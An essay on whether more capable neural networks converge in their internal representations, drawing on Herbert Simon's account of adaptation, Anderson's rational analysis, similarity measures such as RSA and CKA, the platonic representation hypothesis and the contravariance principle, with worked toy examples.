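# Does greater capability make a neural network's internals more determined by its task?

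## Simon's claim about well-adapted artifacts, and how it applies to neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a task, gather examples of it and run a training procedure that automatically adjusts the numbers until the program does the task well. Such programs now translate between languages, label photographs and write software. Engineers can usually measure how well a network performs long before they can explain how it works.

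Some researchers expect networks that do the same job equally well to work increasingly alike inside. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and co-authors put forward in 2024, holds that networks with different data and different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Another possibility is that networks stay different inside, but the differences stop mattering for predicting what the networks will do. People easily confuse these two possibilities, and an argument that Herbert Simon made about clocks, bridges and ants, in lectures he first gave in 1968, helps to separate them.

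### What a network is

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A network arranges them in layers. The first layer takes in the input as a list of numbers (the brightness of each point in a photograph, say), each later layer computes a new list from the one before it, and the last layer gives the answer. In the simplest design a layer computes

new list = f(W × old list + b)

where W and b are the layer's weights and f is a fixed function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and the whole list that a layer produces for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The weights stay put once training ends. The activations change with every input.

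Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, scores how wrong the output is, moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. A random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, determines the starting weights and other chance features of the run, such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed normally produces different weights. A network's architecture is its plan of layers and connections, which engineers settle before training.

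Scale, capability and breadth tend to rise together, but they are different things. Scale is the size of the network and the amount of its training. Capability is how well the network performs over a range of tasks, and breadth is how wide that range is. A chess program may beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in capability if one learned from better examples. If a small network already gets everything right on an easy task, a network a thousand times larger will do no better on it. So if bigger networks turn out to be more alike inside, the cause might be their scale, their capability or their breadth.

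### Inner and outer environments

*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996, third edition) asks how there can be a science of things people design for a purpose, since those things would have been different if their purpose had been different. Simon begins his answer by treating an artifact as a meeting point between its inner environment, which is its own substance and organisation, and its outer environment, which is the surroundings in which it operates. The artifact serves its purpose when the two suit each other. Simon applied the same scheme to living things, because evolution adapts a bird to the air much as an engineer adapts an airplane.

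Many Arctic animals have white fur, which we explain as camouflage against snow. Simon pointed out that this explanation uses little zoology. Someone who has seen the landscape can predict the animals' colour knowing only that they are often hostile to one another, rely on sight to hunt and hide, and are adapted by some process such as natural selection.

Rationality fits a firm's behaviour to its environment, much as selection does for animals. Suppose a firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q and spends 20 on making each one. Its profit is q(100 − q) − 20q, which is greatest at 40 units and a price of 60. If the government then taxes each unit by 10, the best output falls to 35 units and the price rises to 65. We can work this out without knowing whether the owner uses calculus, an accountant's rule or trial and error. In an essay on two kinds of rationality, Simon wrote that once we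 know an actor's goals, the environment alone determines what behaviour is rational. This is part of a definition, though, and it applies to a real firm only to the extent that the firm finds the best price. Simon thought the textbook picture far too simple, since real firms can only guess at how demand varies with price.

The ship's chronometer allows a similar simplification in the other direction, since one can ignore most of the detail of its outer environment. Eighteenth-century navigators needed an accurate clock to work out longitude, but an ordinary clock could not keep time on a rolling deck. The chronometer's designers insulated its mechanism so that the hands kept a constant relation to the true time however the ship moved.

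Simon added that because a well-adapted artifact can be understood from its goal and surroundings, we often find "quite different inner environments" reaching the same goal. His examples include airplanes and birds, dolphins and tuna, and weight-driven and battery-driven clocks. He also considered a device that counts to a thousand. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc would work, since it has 1,080 positions, and so would ten electrical switches, since they have 1,024 settings. Both count perfectly, but they differ in which numbers are close together in each. The numbers 511 and 512 are neighbouring notches on the wheel, while going from one to the other flips all ten switches, which hold numbers in binary.

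### Where the inside shows

Simon's fullest worked example is a motor controller from a 1919 patent. The motor drives a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. At each end of the bed's travel, one of two lugs on the bed strikes a lever, which turns the controller and reverses the motor. To predict when the motor will reverse, one needs to know the distance between the lugs and almost nothing about electricity. Simon wrote that "the behavior takes on the shape of the task environment."

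Simon qualified this. A motor has to obey the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism, and a machine could easily demand quicker reversals than the motor can manage. The motor's behaviour would then depend partly on the task and partly on whatever limited the motor. In Simon's phrase, the properties of the inner system "show through". A bridge in ordinary service behaves simply as a smooth level surface for vehicles, and we learn what it is made of only when somebody overloads it. Even then we learn only about the parts that limited its performance.

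Simon extends the argument to animals and people with the example of an ant on a beach. The ant's track is irregular and hard to describe because of the dunelets and pebbles it goes around, and another small creature with the same home would leave much the same track. Simon proposed that an ant is quite simple as a behaving system, however complicated its cells may be, and then proposed the same of human beings. He qualified the claim about humans by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to.

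That hedge matters for networks because a network stores most of its knowledge in its weights. If stored knowledge belongs to the outer environment, as Simon suggested for people, the inner environment includes only the architecture, the size and the arithmetic, and a difference in weights between two trained networks counts as a difference in their surroundings. Simon also moved the boundary when he discussed the theory of the firm in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he drew it at the entrepreneur's skin and left the factory outside. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), a paper on how to describe the surroundings in which agents act, criticizes Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell for blurring the difference between agent and environment in their theory of problem solving. Asking whether networks come to resemble one another inside requires counting the weights as inside, which fits Simon's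 own definition in his first chapter. The inner environment then consists of the network's weights, activations and computations, the outer environment consists of the task and data it must handle, and training takes the place of natural selection.

### Two readings of adaptation

Simon's argument supports the claim that if a network is good at its task, we can predict its behaviour from what the task requires, without examining its internals. This is predictive irrelevance. Representational convergence is a different claim, that good networks have similar internals.

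Neither claim implies the other. Two networks with identical internals will behave alike, but both may be wrong, and then the task does not predict what they do. Two networks that are always right will also behave alike, but their internals may differ as much as the wheel and the switches do. This gives four possible cases.

| | The task alone predicts behaviour | Prediction also takes knowledge of the internals |
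|---|---|---|
| **Internals shared** | Two clocks of one design, both keeping good time. Two networks that translate well and use the same internal steps. | Two overloaded bridges of one design and one steel, which fail in the same way. Two networks with the same blind spot. |
| **Internals varied** | A weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock, both keeping good time. Two networks that translate equally well by different internal steps. | A steel bridge and a timber bridge, both overloaded. Two networks that make different mistakes. |

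Both claims can be true to different degrees, and a system can move from one cell to another. For example, a bridge moves from the left column to the right when its load becomes too heavy.

Simon's claim belongs in the lower left cell, so long as the artifact is working within its limits. He asserted that we can predict an artifact's behaviour with minimal assumptions about its inside, and he called the variety of insides "an instant corollary". "Corollary" is slightly too strong. If I can predict what a clock will show without knowing its mechanism, then a different mechanism would have served as well, but whether different mechanisms exist depends on who built the clocks and how. Simon relied on examples to show that they do. The examples are good, and he meant them to be typical, since he wrote that ordinarily many functionally equivalent systems can reach a given goal. His argument therefore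 does not support representational convergence. Convergence also partly conflicts with his view, because he found variety among things that are very good at what they do, which is where the platonic representation hypothesis predicts sameness.

The conflict is only partial, because one of Simon's own examples gives some support to the other side. A clock used at sea needed many delicate properties that make little or no difference to a clock on land, so the harder environment ruled out mechanisms that the easier one allowed. Simon did not draw out the general idea that harder goals have fewer solutions, which Cao and Yamins later developed into what they call the contravariance principle.

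Simon also expected internals to be alike at a coarser level. His phrase "inner environment" covers both a computer's hardware and the organisation of its parts, but his discussion of computers separates the two. He observed that almost nothing in the behaviour of a properly working computer depends on the hardware, while the organisation of its parts does affect what it does. He also noted that nearly all computers share a broad organisation, with an active processor and a separate memory. With Newell he went further, in the hypothesis that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and transforms structures of symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If such a system is necessary, every generally intelligent thing must have that much in common inside. This is much less specific than the claim that two networks arrange photographs of dogs in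 the same pattern of activations. Any statement about shared internals therefore has to specify a level, because two systems can share an organisation even if all their numerical values differ.

### Simon against rational analysis

In the late 1980s, psychologists disputed how far behaviour can be predicted without knowing the mind's internal structure. John Anderson, Simon's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent fifteen years building theories of the mind's internal machinery. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) argued that the experimental results behind such theories revealed very little about the inside of the head and a lot about the world outside it. His alternative, rational analysis, starts from the hypothesis that the mind always works to optimise the adaptation of behaviour. The theorist states the goals, builds a formal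 model of the environment, makes minimal assumptions about limits on computation, derives the best behaviour, compares it with experiments and, if it does not fit, starts again. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* Anderson likewise traced his predictions to the statistics of the environment rather than to any assumed structure of the mind.

Anderson's main example was memory. Let P be the probability that a person needs a given memory now, C_R the loss from failing to retrieve a memory that is needed, and C_P the loss from retrieving a useless one. The best policy is to go through memories from the most probable downwards and stop when P × C_R falls below (1 − P) × C_P. The theory then needs only an estimate of P. Recording when people need each fact is impractical, so Anderson borrowed a mathematical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and become less popular with age.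 From this he derived practice and forgetting curves like those psychologists find in the laboratory. He made the same argument about the neural-network models of the time, which researchers valued for picking out the typical features of a category. In his view, people form categories because objects in the world fall into groups that help to predict their properties. Anderson accepted that mechanisms exist, but he looked for the explanation in the structure of the environment.

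Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, replied that psychologists cannot study only the environment, and he gave several reasons. They could if people were perfectly adaptable, just as the shape of gelatin depends on its mould and not on the properties of gelatin. But a person usually has more than one goal, such as speed and accuracy, and we can't tell which behaviour is optimal until we know how the person weighs them. The available options are seldom known in advance, because people spend much of their time inventing them. And people settle for a good enough answer because searching for the best one would take too long.

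Simon's evidence came from puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg under strict rules, different people use different strategies in identical circumstances, and the strategies cannot all be optimal. The letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5, shows how different methods can reach the same answer. A solver could try every assignment of digits, up to 362,880 of them. Assigning the letters one at a time and dropping each line at its first contradiction would, by Simon's count, reduce the search to a tree of 68 branches. Someone who reasoned from the most informative columns would need almost no trial and error. All three solvers would write down 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, but they could be told apart by the time they took, the order of their steps and the mistakes they made.

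Simon concluded that optimising theories depend on "side conditions" at least as much as on the assumption of optimality. These conditions are a person's goals, stored knowledge, ways of generating options, and limits of memory and calculation. He told psychologists to look for the laws of an adaptive system in these conditions, which they could discover only by observing people. *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's method, supports the reading that his models include the internal architecture as well as the constraints of the environment.

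Anderson's programme has not failed, but its record gives some support to Simon's caution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes rational analyses as mostly reconstructions of results experimenters already had, and cites one successful novel prediction, about how context and recency combine when people complete words. It is much easier to see afterwards that a behaviour suited its environment than to deduce the behaviour beforehand. The claim that a network's internals do not matter for prediction should therefore be tested on predictions made before the behaviour is observed.

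For networks, the side conditions are size, architecture, the knowledge that training happened to leave in the weights, and the method the network uses to reach its answers. Simon's account implies that these will be hard to see on tasks that a network does perfectly and easier to see near the limit of its ability. Greater capability raises that limit but does not remove it, and people tend to give more capable networks harder work.

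### Telling the task apart from shared ingredients

Two capable networks may have similar internals because the task forced them into the same solution, but shared training data, architecture or training method could each produce the similarity by itself. Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. A dolphin and a tuna have similar streamlined bodies because both must move fast through water, while a dolphin and a whale have similar lungs because they descend from the same air-breathing ancestor. Only the similarity between the dolphin and the tuna is good evidence about what the environment demands.

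A fair test has to vary the task separately from the architecture, the data and the training method. If the task determines the internals, networks that do the same task equally well should stay alike when researchers change the other three. If those three are responsible, networks that share them should stay alike when researchers change the task. Even untrained networks of one architecture may resemble each other to some degree, and no task can explain that part of the likeness.

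The easiest networks to compare are those that differ only in their random seed, since they share the task and every other ingredient. If their internals differ in some respect, the task did not determine that respect, even in combination with the other ingredients. Agreement is harder to interpret because it might be due to any of the things they share.

Training data are the hardest ingredient to separate from the task. For a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, the texts are very nearly the task itself, and in Simon's terms both belong to the outer environment. Researchers can still train networks on separate collections of text that describe the same world. Two networks trained on the same web pages may both have learned an accidental feature of those pages, such as a passage that appears thousands of times. If networks trained on different collections still have similar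 internals, the similarity is less likely to come from such an accident.

The claim is that networks' internals grow more alike as the networks get better at what they do. To test it, researchers would have to compare stronger and weaker networks of the same size, and larger and smaller networks of the same capability. Otherwise they would mistake a trend that comes from size alone for an effect of capability.

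## How the internals of two networks are compared

All of these tests need a measure of how similar two networks are internally. Comparing their weights one at a time fails because two networks can compute exactly the same thing with different weights.

### Why the weights do not line up

Each position in a layer's list of activations is a unit. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations for some input are 4 and 7, and the next layer multiplies them by weights of 2 and 3 and adds the results to get 29. If we swap the two units along with their weights, the activations become 7 and 4, the weights become 3 and 2, and the sum is still 29. The network behaves the same on every input, although its weights are in a different order. A layer of 100 units has more than 10^157 possible orderings, and which one a network has depends on its random seed. Unit 12 in one network therefore has no particular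 connection to unit 12 in another.

Units can also change scale. In a network whose function f replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying the weights (and the b) that lead into a unit by 10 makes its activations ten times larger, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by 10 cancels the effect. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe the general case. Write the activations for a set of inputs as a table X, with one row per input, and the next layer's weights as a matrix W, so that the next layer works from the product XW. For any matrix A that has an inverse,

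(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

and so a suitable change in the next layer's weights undoes the change from X to XA. Rotation is one such change. If we picture each input as a point whose coordinates are its activations, a rotation turns the whole cloud of points about the origin. The coordinates change, but the distances between points do not.

Neuroscientists had already faced this problem when testing computer models against recordings of brain activity, which seemed to require deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids that question by comparing how each system relates the inputs to one another. A researcher shows the same pictures to both systems, measures the distance between each system's responses to every pair of pictures, and compares the two tables of distances. Each table has one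 row and one column per picture, regardless of how many units the system has, so a layer with 500 units can be compared with one that has 4,000.

### Three scores

Let n be the number of items, and let x_i and y_i be the representations of item i in networks A and B. Both networks usually receive the same items. To compare an image network with a text network, researchers treat a matched pair, such as a photograph and its caption, as one item.

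Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from the distance d_A(i, j) between x_i and x_j, and the distance d_B(i, j) between y_i and y_j. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 such distances in each network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = correlation of d_A(i, j) with d_B(i, j), over all pairs i < j

The RSA score runs from −1 to 1. Some researchers use the ordinary correlation and others use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. The choice of distance also matters, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Rotating the space doesn't change the score when the distances are straight-line distances, but it can when responses are compared by their correlation across units, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally did.

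Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. First subtract from each unit its average over all the items. Then let K_ij be the result of multiplying x_i and x_j entry by entry and adding up, and let L_ij be the same for y_i and y_j. In its simplest, linear form,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and it falls towards 0 as the two tables have less in common.

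Some earlier researchers argued that a similarity score should not be affected by any invertible linear change to a layer, since the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons against this. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are items, which is common, a linear change can in general turn any arrangement of the items into any other, so every such network would get the same score. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Networks that start from different random weights tend to spread the same inputs out along similar main directions, and a score that disregarded scale would not reflect this. They also tested CKA on two networks of the same design trained from different starting weights, where each layer of one should match the same layer of the other. CKA identified the matching layers, and the older measures often did not.

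The mutual nearest-neighbour score drops most of the distances. Let S_A(i) be the set of the k items nearest to item i in network A, and S_B(i) the same in network B. Then

score = (1/n) Σ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the items in both sets. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set k to 10 and used about a thousand items, so their score depends on only the closest one per cent of items to each item. They explained that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That is reasonable, but they also reported that they had tried CKA first and had found only a very weak trend. When they moved gradually from CKA towards a measure restricted to near neighbours, the trend became clearer. The measure therefore affects how much convergence there is to report.

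Small differences in definition also change the score. Some researchers divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across both sets instead of by k. If two networks share five of ten neighbours, this gives 0.33 instead of 0.5.

| Change to one network's activations | RSA, straight-line distances | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | same | same | same |
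| Rotate the space | same | same | same |
| Multiply every activation by one positive number | same | same | same |
| Add one fixed list to every item's activations | same | same | same, unless each list is first rescaled to length 1, as Huh and colleagues do |
| Distort all the distances but keep their order | same with rank correlation, otherwise can change | can change | same |
| Multiply a single unit by 10 | can change | can change | can change |

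Three items on a line are enough to check the fifth row. If network A puts them at 0, 1 and 3 and network B puts them at 0, 1 and 30, the order of the distances is the same in both, so each item has the same k nearest neighbours in both for every k. CKA is 0.91 and RSA with ordinary correlation is 0.88.

The last row is more problematic because, as we saw, one unit's activations can be made ten times larger without changing the network's outputs. Suppose three items have activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The third item is nearest to the first. If the second unit's activations grow tenfold, the third item moves to (0, 10) and the second item becomes the nearest. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the related point that RSA and linear CKA scores can also fall when a network merely contains extra copies of some of its units. A low score may therefore reflect a difference that has no effect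 on what the network does.

High scores need care as well, since unrelated networks can score above zero by chance.

### Six photographs

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, process the same six photographs, two each of spaniels, wolves and tractors. For simplicity, each network has a single unit, so it represents each photograph as one number. Network A represents the spaniels as 0 and 1, the wolves as 10 and 11, and the tractors as 100 and 101. Network B represents the spaniels the same way, but the tractors as 10 and 11 and the wolves as 100 and 101.

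With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of each photograph in both networks is the other photograph of the same thing, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1, the highest possible. The fifteen distances look quite different.

| Photographs compared | Distances in A | Distances in B |
|---|---|---|
| The two of each kind | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spaniels and wolves | 10, 11, 9, 10 | 100, 101, 99, 100 |
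| Spaniels and tractors | 100, 101, 99, 100 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Wolves and tractors | 90, 91, 89, 90 | 90, 89, 91, 90 |

Both lists contain the same fifteen numbers in a different order, so they have the same mean, 803/15 or about 53.5, and the same spread. To get the ordinary correlation, we subtract the mean from every distance, multiply the two results for each pair of photographs and add up, which gives about −2,582. Dividing by the sum of squared deviations, about 29,822, gives

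RSA ≈ −2,582 / 29,822 ≈ −0.09

Rank correlation gives 0.04, and CKA is 0.11. By these scores the two networks have almost nothing in common.

Both results are correct, but they describe different kinds of similarity. The networks agree perfectly on which photograph is most similar to each one, but they arrange kinds of thing differently, because in network B a spaniel is much closer to a tractor than to a wolf.

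The neighbour score also depends heavily on k. For the same six photographs it is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2, 0.33 at k = 3, 0.75 at k = 4 and 1 at k = 5. The last value is meaningless, because each photograph's five nearest neighbours are always the other five photographs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score always reaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless k and the number of items are given with it.

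### Levels of sameness

Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty measures. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter on comparing brains and AI models, describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". Some of the disagreement is about technique, but much of it arises because "the same internals" can refer to different levels.

The strictest comparison is of weights. Two networks with the same architecture and weights are copies of each other, so they match at every other level too. Two networks match in geometry if all the distances between their representations are the same apart from overall scale, even if their weights are completely different. Networks that match in geometry also match in neighbourhoods, but the six photographs show that networks can match in neighbourhoods without matching in geometry.

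Decodable information is what a separate program could read from a network's activations. The program is usually simple, often a weighted sum of the activations followed by a cut-off. In network A, a cut-off at 50 separates the tractors from the animals. In network B, the tractors lie between the spaniels and the wolves, so separating them takes two cut-offs. The two networks have identical nearest neighbours but differ in what a simple program can read from them. Conversely, multiplying one unit's activations by ten can change the nearest neighbours, but a program can still read exactly the same things if it divides its weight on that unit by ten.

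Simon's notched wheel and ten switches also hold the same information with different neighbours. On the wheel, the ten positions nearest to 511 are 506 to 510 and 512 to 516. Only three of these, 507, 509 and 510, are among the ten settings that differ from 511 by one switch, so the two devices share three of their ten neighbours at 511.

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. The method is closely related to decoding, but it uses the second network's late layers in place of a simple program.

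None of the three scores directly measures a network's algorithm, the series of steps by which it gets from input to output. If every aeroplane in a set of photographs is against blue sky and every dog is on green grass, a network that sorts them by shape and a network that sorts them by background colour could arrange them in nearly the same way and score high on all three measures. The difference would appear only with a photograph such as one of a dog on a blue carpet. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry could explain contradictory findings about how closely networks resemble the visual systems of primates.

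Behaviour only loosely constrains these levels. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step accounts for the difference. But networks with different representations can still give the same outputs, as with Simon's clocks. Two networks may also agree on a set of inputs merely because the inputs are easy.

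Researchers often choose a coarser level of comparison on purpose. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, want a description of brain activity that leaves out noise and differences between individual brains when these don't affect the computation. They therefore move from geometry to topology, which describes roughly which responses lie close together. This is fine as long as the conclusions are limited to the level measured.

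In the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues describe networks as measuring the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, but their main evidence is about which items are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks tests of similarity by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every two networks that pass it also pass the other. It places the hypothesis at the top, because it requires agreement on all distances, and the evidence for it near the bottom. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance and concluded that networks converge only on neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues dispute part of that and think the question of distances is still open. Any claim that networks converge therefore needs a stated level of similarity, because evidence at one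 level may give little support for convergence at the next.

### What the activations represent

Even if two networks agreed at all of these levels, there would still be a question about what their activations represent. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) that measures of similarity cannot answer it.

Engineers call any internal encoding that a network can use a "representation". Philosophers of mind reserve the word for a state that is about something and can therefore be wrong about it. Landau and Keren draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", and we cannot say, as we would like to, that it means "dog" and that the horse caused a mistake.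 Even when the person sees a real dog, the state depends on the dog, the light it reflects and the image in the eye, and we cannot tell from the correlation alone which of these the state is about.

One well-known reply is that a state's meaning depends on its function, so a state means "dog" if its job in the system is to help the animal respond to dogs. In older versions of this theory, evolution determines that job, which would rule out neural networks because they did not evolve. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can also give internal states a function. A trained network could then qualify, but a table of distances among photographs would not establish this. A researcher would have to find out which states matter, what later parts of the network do with them, and how they contribute to success or failure at a task.

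This objection applies to the ambitious reading of the platonic representation hypothesis, on which convergence shows that networks are recovering the structure of the world itself. It does not dispute the measured similarities, and Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading, on which networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. Huh and colleagues mostly argue for something like the modest reading, since by "reality" they mean the joint distribution over the events that generate the data.

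Landau and Keren also cite the chance effects that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical example of Fodor's problem, but the connection is loose. Researchers can correct a score for chance, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if the score were perfect, because two networks could agree on every distance and both place a badly lit horse among the dogs.

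## Arguments that harder tasks leave fewer internal solutions

In their platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". In 2021, Bansal and co-authors had already described the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, which they called the Anna Karenina scenario after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The platonic representation hypothesis adds that this shared representation is a model of the events that produced the data. Its proponents accept that networks cannot agree about information that only one of them receives. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

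### Three proposed causes

Training can be written as a search:

trained network = the f in F with the smallest (average error of f on the data + penalty on f)

Here F is the set of functions that a network of a given size and architecture can compute, and the penalty makes the search favour some of them. Huh and colleagues derive one cause of convergence from each part of the formula.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* bases its multitask scaling hypothesis on the error term of the training objective. Each example and each task adds a constraint, so fewer representations can serve a hundred tasks than can serve ten. Predicting the next word of ordinary text already involves a wide range of tasks, because the text covers so many subjects.

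The capacity hypothesis concerns F, the set of functions a network can represent. If one representation is best, small networks may be unable to reach it and may settle on different approximations, while large networks are more likely to be able to represent it and so to converge on it.

According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks favour simple fits to the data, and larger networks favour them more strongly. This bias may come from an explicit penalty, but Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks lean towards simple solutions without one. They need this third cause because, as they concede, two networks can give the same outputs by different internal means. For example, a network with a billion weights could detect dogs in a far more complicated way than a network with a million.

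### The contravariance principle

Huh and colleagues credit the multitask argument to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who were trying to explain brains. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) note that biologists often explain an organ's form by its function, which works only if few other forms could perform that function. They picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's weights and its height is the network's performance. If there is a single peak, any system that does the task well must have roughly the features found there. If there are many peaks far apart, the features of any one system depend mostly on accidents of its history. Their contravariance principle is that more challenging goals have smaller sets of solutions.

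Cao and Yamins use the example of V1, an early visual area of the brain where many cells respond to edges. Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible, and edge-like patterns emerged without being built in. Deeper networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories predict recordings from V1 considerably better than that network does. The categories matter only at the last layer, so Cao and Yamins conclude that a demand at the end of a network can shape the layers near its start. They also mention a model that has direct access to each object's category and so does the task perfectly. It predicts responses in a higher visual area less well than the trained networks, which had to work from pixels, so perfect performance alone was not enough to produce the resemblance.

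Cao and Yamins say that the goal determines the shape of the landscape only once we have committed to a type of architecture. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi restate the principle for "a fixed architecture size" and call the original informal because it did not define task difficulty or the size of the solution set mathematically. They also distinguish it from the platonic hypothesis. Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, while Huh and colleagues compare networks whose tasks may have nothing in common except the world they concern. Getting from contravariance to the platonic hypothesis requires assuming that tasks drawn from one world impose much the same constraints.

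### Two lamps

A very small task is enough to test these arguments. Two lamps, a and b, are each off (0) or on (1), and a network must output 1 if exactly one of them is on. There are four possible inputs and therefore sixteen possible yes-or-no functions. Each correct answer we insist on halves the number that remain, from sixteen to eight, four, two and one. The full task fixes the function completely. Here are two networks that compute it, where f replaces negative numbers with zero:

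P: units f(a − b) and f(b − a); output = first unit + second unit

Q: units f(a + b) and f(a + b − 1); output = first unit − 2 × second unit

| Lamps (a, b) | Correct output | Units in P | Units in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Network P has the same activations when both lamps are off as when both are on. Network Q distinguishes those two cases but has the same activations whichever single lamp is on. The two networks are the same size and always give the same output, yet they differ in the distances between their activations, in which activations are nearest neighbours, and in what another program could read from them. A constraint on outputs rules out a function along with every way of computing it, but doesn't reduce the variety of ways to compute a function that remains.

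A defender of contravariance can fairly reply that the task is too easy. Suppose the lamps have dimmers, so that a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network must output the difference in brightness. This task includes the old one. With both lamps at one half, the correct output is 0, which P gives, while Q gives 1. The harder task rules out Q because it includes inputs on which the two methods give different outputs. Photographs and text supply an enormous variety of inputs, so ties like the one between P and Q should be much rarer in large networks than in toy ones.

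Now let the network have a third unit:

R: units f(a), f(b) and f(b − a); output = first unit − second unit + 2 × third unit

R is correct at every brightness and retains how bright each lamp is, whereas P loses that information whenever the lamps match. The harder task removed one solution, but the extra unit allowed another. This matters for the platonic hypothesis because engineers usually give networks more data and more weights at the same time. The contravariance principle describes what happens when difficulty rises and size does not, so it does not predict whether the number of solutions rises or falls when both increase. The capacity argument doesn't settle this either. A larger F is more likely to contain the best solution, but P and R are equally good because both have zero error.

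Yamins and Nayebi answer the worry about spare weights by counting only the units whose nonlinearity the task uses, and comparing that number with the width of the layer instead of the total number of weights. In R, the first two units would not count, because brightness is never negative and so f has no effect on them. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that in real networks the task requires a moderate or high share of the units, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is fairly indirect, because it shows that some of the added units help but not how many the network could lose. They say that estimating the share would take experiments, such as removing units and measuring the damage.

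A harder task could also leave fewer solutions without making them more similar. Yamins and Nayebi infer greater similarity from the smaller number with a "therefore". Suppose an easy task has ten solutions, nine of one kind and one of another. Two different solutions picked at random differ in kind one time in five. If a harder task leaves one solution of each kind, the two always differ in kind. Real tasks may rarely work like this, but we can't rule it out from the number of solutions alone.

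### What counts as simple

The simplicity argument works better on this example than one might expect. Weight decay, a common method that Huh and colleagues mention, penalizes the sum of a network's squared weights. That sum is 6 for P and 10 for R. Rescaling every unit to make the sums as small as possible reduces them only to about 5.7 and 9.7. Training with weight decay would therefore favour P over R, although both perform the task perfectly.

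This works because the penalty applies to the implementation. A preference for simple input-output functions would not favor P or R over the other, because both compute the same function. Anyone who argues that simplicity causes convergence has to show that the simplicity bias applies to the internals.

The network's architecture also matters. Suppose the lamps are again only on or off, but f squares its input instead of removing negative numbers. A single unit, (a − b)², now does the whole task. It has the same activation whichever lamp is on, while P's activations depend on which lamp it is. Each network may be the simplest of its architecture, yet their internals differ. A simplicity bias could therefore explain why networks of the same architecture resemble each other, but not why networks of different architectures would, and the platonic hypothesis covers both cases.

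### Tasks that a network only partly solves

The multitask argument concerns representations that are competent for all N tasks, which most networks lack. Suppose a task consists of ten separate skills. A network can have all ten in only one way, but it can have exactly seven in 120 ways, and two networks with seven each might share only four. With twenty skills, a network can reach the same 70 per cent score in 38,760 ways. A harder task can therefore increase the variety among networks if the score stays at 70 per cent. Simon's overloaded bridge is a similar case.

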